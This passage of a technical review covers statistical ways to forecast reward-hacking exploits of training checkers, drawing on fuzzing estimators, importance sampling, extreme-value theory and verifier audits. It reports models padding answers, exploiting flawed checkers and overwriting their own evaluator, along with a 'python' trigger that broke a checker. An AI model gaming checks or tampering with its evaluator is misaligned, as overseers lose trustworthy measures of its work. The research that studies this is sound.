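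*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method from ecology to fuzzing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal or plant they sample belongs to a species their survey has not yet recorded. In Böhme's main example, a species is a path through the program's code, and a crash on a path counts as a different species from a normal run on it. A first crash is therefore always a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a first crash. This bound is usable even if the fuzzer has found no crashes.

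Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 routes through the code exactly once, which puts the chance that the next input takes a new route at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 such routes remained, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

The number of species remaining is harder to estimate. A common formula is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, this gave about 1,430 undiscovered routes, but AFL found only about 450 more in the rest of the week. At 24 hours, it gave about 107, and AFL went on to find about 300. The formula was off by a factor of about three in each direction within a single run.

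Böhme notes that ecologists normally extrapolate only to about twice the sample size. By that standard, a pilot of 4,000 outputs provides little information about the number of distinct flaws in a run of 76,800.

### Searches that change as they learn

Good–Turing assumes the rates stay fixed, but a coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by building on inputs that reached new code. Ten minutes into Böhme's run, a related formula predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark. AFL actually covered 83.3%, because its discoveries had led it to a new part of the program.

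In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias. The probability of finding a particular error rises during the search, so estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

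Later attempts to correct for this bias have had mixed success. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested three estimators on eight programs under coverage-guided fuzzing. One restarts its counts at intervals, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program. The other two make a separate estimate for each seed input and average the results. The better of these was about 30 times too high on average, though overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

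The new-species bound can also be very loose. When Lee and Böhme used plain random fuzzing on four programs with known crashes, even their improved estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the actual chance of a crash. Most new behaviour in a program is harmless, and the same is probably true of a checker.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, forecast the rate of new discoveries instead. They cut the record of a run into overlapping pieces and shuffled the inputs within each piece, so that each piece looked like a sample from a fixed distribution. They then plotted the estimated discovery rates against time on logarithmic axes and extended the straight line. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times lower than that of the standard ecological formula. The method did well up to three times the length of the existing run,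 but a large training run exceeds its pilot by far more than that.

### Exploits too rare to sample

If an exploit appears once in a million outputs, a developer can avoid drawing millions of samples by steering the model towards it and correcting for the steering afterwards. This is called importance sampling. Each exploit in the steered sample counts with a weight of

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the steered model)

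Suppose the original model starts its reasoning with a certain phrase once in a million outputs, and half of these outputs are exploits. A steered version uses the phrase one time in ten. In 1,000 steered outputs, about 100 start with the phrase and 50 are exploits. Each exploit gets a weight of 0.00001, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in 2 million. This is correct if the phrase is the only route to the exploit. If the original model usually reaches the exploit by a route that the steered model rarely takes, the estimate will almost always be too low.

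EleutherAI tried this on GPT-OSS 20B while fine-tuning it on exploits. To steer the model, the group trained a second copy to write exploits without reasoning. The group then let this copy reason and gave the first words of its reasoning to the original model as an opening. The table compares the estimates with the rates EleutherAI measured by ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error |
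|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 | About 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 91 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 | 5 times too low |
| 100 | 110%, which is impossible | 44% | 2.5 times too high |

A developer who trusted the first estimate would expect 0.0002 exploits in 76,800 outputs, while the measured rate at the first checkpoint implies about 22. That rate rests on only two exploits, but so small a sample can't explain an error this large. EleutherAI's explanation is that most early exploits looked accidental. The steered openings were about cheating, so they missed the ordinary reasoning that was producing exploits.

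The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. Given one kind that later passed 10% and one that didn't, the method ranked the first higher 90% of the time using checkpoints up to about step 5, and every time using checkpoints up to about step 14. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the openings, the predictions were no better than chance.

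EleutherAI warns that this test was probably too easy. It had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negatives came from control models that had never trained on exploits. Telling those controls from the other models is much easier than predicting which exploit will emerge in a reinforcement learning run, which EleutherAI didn't attempt.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model's chance of misbehaving varies greatly from prompt to prompt, and in a large run the riskiest prompts can account for most of the danger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict how risky the worst prompt in a larger set will be.

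They first measure p, the probability that the model misbehaves, for each prompt in a small sample. They convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n prompts. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p for the riskiest prompt by a constant factor.

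If the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = 1 in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 1 in 100,000, then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. If each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has p of about 1 in 15,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 has p of about 1 in 3,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecast was off by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. It was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The method underestimated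 the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers up to 500,000 prompts once each. With a sample of 1,000, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of the tests used the probability of one specific text, which a developer can calculate without sampling. This calculation would suit exploits that are fixed strings, such as a lone "{". When Lyu and colleagues replaced sampled frequencies with the calculated probabilities of such strings, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns just as well. Programs that tamper with their tests can take countless forms, so a developer would have to estimate the probability of tampering by sampling repeatedly on every task.

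Jones and colleagues didn't apply the method to checker exploits, and a discrete bug could easily make it fail. If one task in 5,000 has a broken test file, a sample of 1,000 tasks probably won't include one, and the line fitted to the sampled tasks won't reflect the bug. For checkers with graded scores, the size of an error can matter as much as its frequency. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the same theory to the risk that further fuzzing will reveal a larger discrepancy than any seen so far.

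### Auditing a checker before training against it

The forecasts so far concern how often exploits appear, but a developer also needs to know what will happen to them during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a setting where the true reward of every output can be calculated. The model sees a request and an access-control decision, such as blocking a file transfer, and has to explain which of ten features of the request determined the decision. A program can work out the correct features exactly, so the true reward measures how well the features the model cites match them.

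The researchers then built flawed versions of this checker. Before training, they used each one to score prepared explanations of known quality, and recorded its selection error and the sign of its gap. *Selection error* is the probability that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The *sign of the gap* shows whether the checker scores explanations too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic) on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps. The model's true reward started at 0.731.

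| What the checker rewarded | Selection error | True reward after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | Improvement |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | Padding with irrelevant features |
| Citing the right features, however many wrong ones | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
| The exact reasons, with 15% random reading errors | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | Weaker learning, no padding |
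| Only the correct decision word | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 of 150 steps taught the model nothing |
| The exact reasons under outdated rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875 and 0.840 | No harm |

Selection error alone can't predict the outcome. The third and fourth checkers in the table had nearly the same selection error, but the model padded its answers only under the optimistic one. Under this report's definition, padding is reward hacking through an incomplete metric, not a checker exploit, because those checkers worked as designed. A short pilot also measures how often all the rewards in a group are equal, which identifies checkers that will soon stop providing a training signal.

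The researchers also informally expected hacking with a judge model because, at the start of training, it gave explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. This guess was wrong. The judge ranked explanations fairly well in the audit, and the trained model ended at 0.865, level with the result from the exact checker.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact checker, as

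damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the rewards differ enough to teach the model something. In the first set of runs, β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the predicted damage is 0.18 for an optimistic checker and 0.08 for a pessimistic one.

These constants did not hold in a second implementation, where β was 0.565 and 0.175. The original formula would have overestimated the damage there at least threefold. The four kinds of outcome recurred, and optimistic checkers again did more damage. The audit therefore seems to predict what kind of trouble a run will have, but not how bad it will be. This evidence comes from one kind of task and models of about 4 billion parameters.

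### When the forecasts fail

*The model changes during training.* Estimates from sampled outputs describe the model that produced them, and reinforcement learning alters that model at every step. Even the exposure score, which predicted the first exploit well, did not predict which pattern would replace it. A short training pilot can also mislead. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that could overwrite their own evaluator. Their early attempts failed and they tried less often, but later attempts succeeded, and one model reached a hacking rate of 99.9%. A pilot that ended before those later attempts would have recorded a falling rate.

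Chance can also make a pilot look safe. The same review cites a setup in which training collapsed under 5 of 10 random seeds. If half of all runs collapse, three pilot runs will all come out clean one time in eight. Three clean runs are weak evidence of safety, since under the exact form of the 3/n bound they are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 63%.

A forecast based on a list of known flaws can miss one that nobody listed. Lyu and colleagues measured 14 known patterns, so their forecasts don't cover any others. Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the danger of padding because some of the explanations they prepared were padded. A real flaw may be much harder to guess. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* cites, researchers made a checker wrongly accept answers with the trigger "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Few auditors would think to test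 that word. Good–Turing does allow for unlisted flaws, provided someone recognises the ones that appear in the pilot.

The Good–Turing guarantee no longer applies if a stronger model replaces the one in the pilot. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similarly or less efficient fuzzer, and a more capable model is a more efficient searcher. Arunkumar and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale with Phi-3.5-mini. Training against an optimistic checker did the model no clear harm at first. After more fine-tuning on the task had raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, training against the same checker clearly harmed it.

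If a monitor catches a share d of exploits, a pilot of n outputs with no detections gives an upper bound of 3/(dn) on the exploit rate. For 4,000 outputs, the bound is 0.075% if the monitor catches every exploit and 0.125% if it catches 60%. The higher bound corresponds to 96 exploits in a run of 76,800 outputs. If the monitor never catches a certain kind of exploit, the pilot gives no bound for that kind.

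The value of d is uncertain. Wan and colleagues note that published accuracy figures for robot checkers often lack confidence intervals and apply only to the kind of output used to measure them. One checker's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded videos and model-generated videos. Outputs from a model trained against the checker may differ even more from those in the pilot. Experts can read a random sample of accepted outputs instead of relying on the monitor, but finding no exploits in 300 outputs does not rule out a hacked share of up to 1%.
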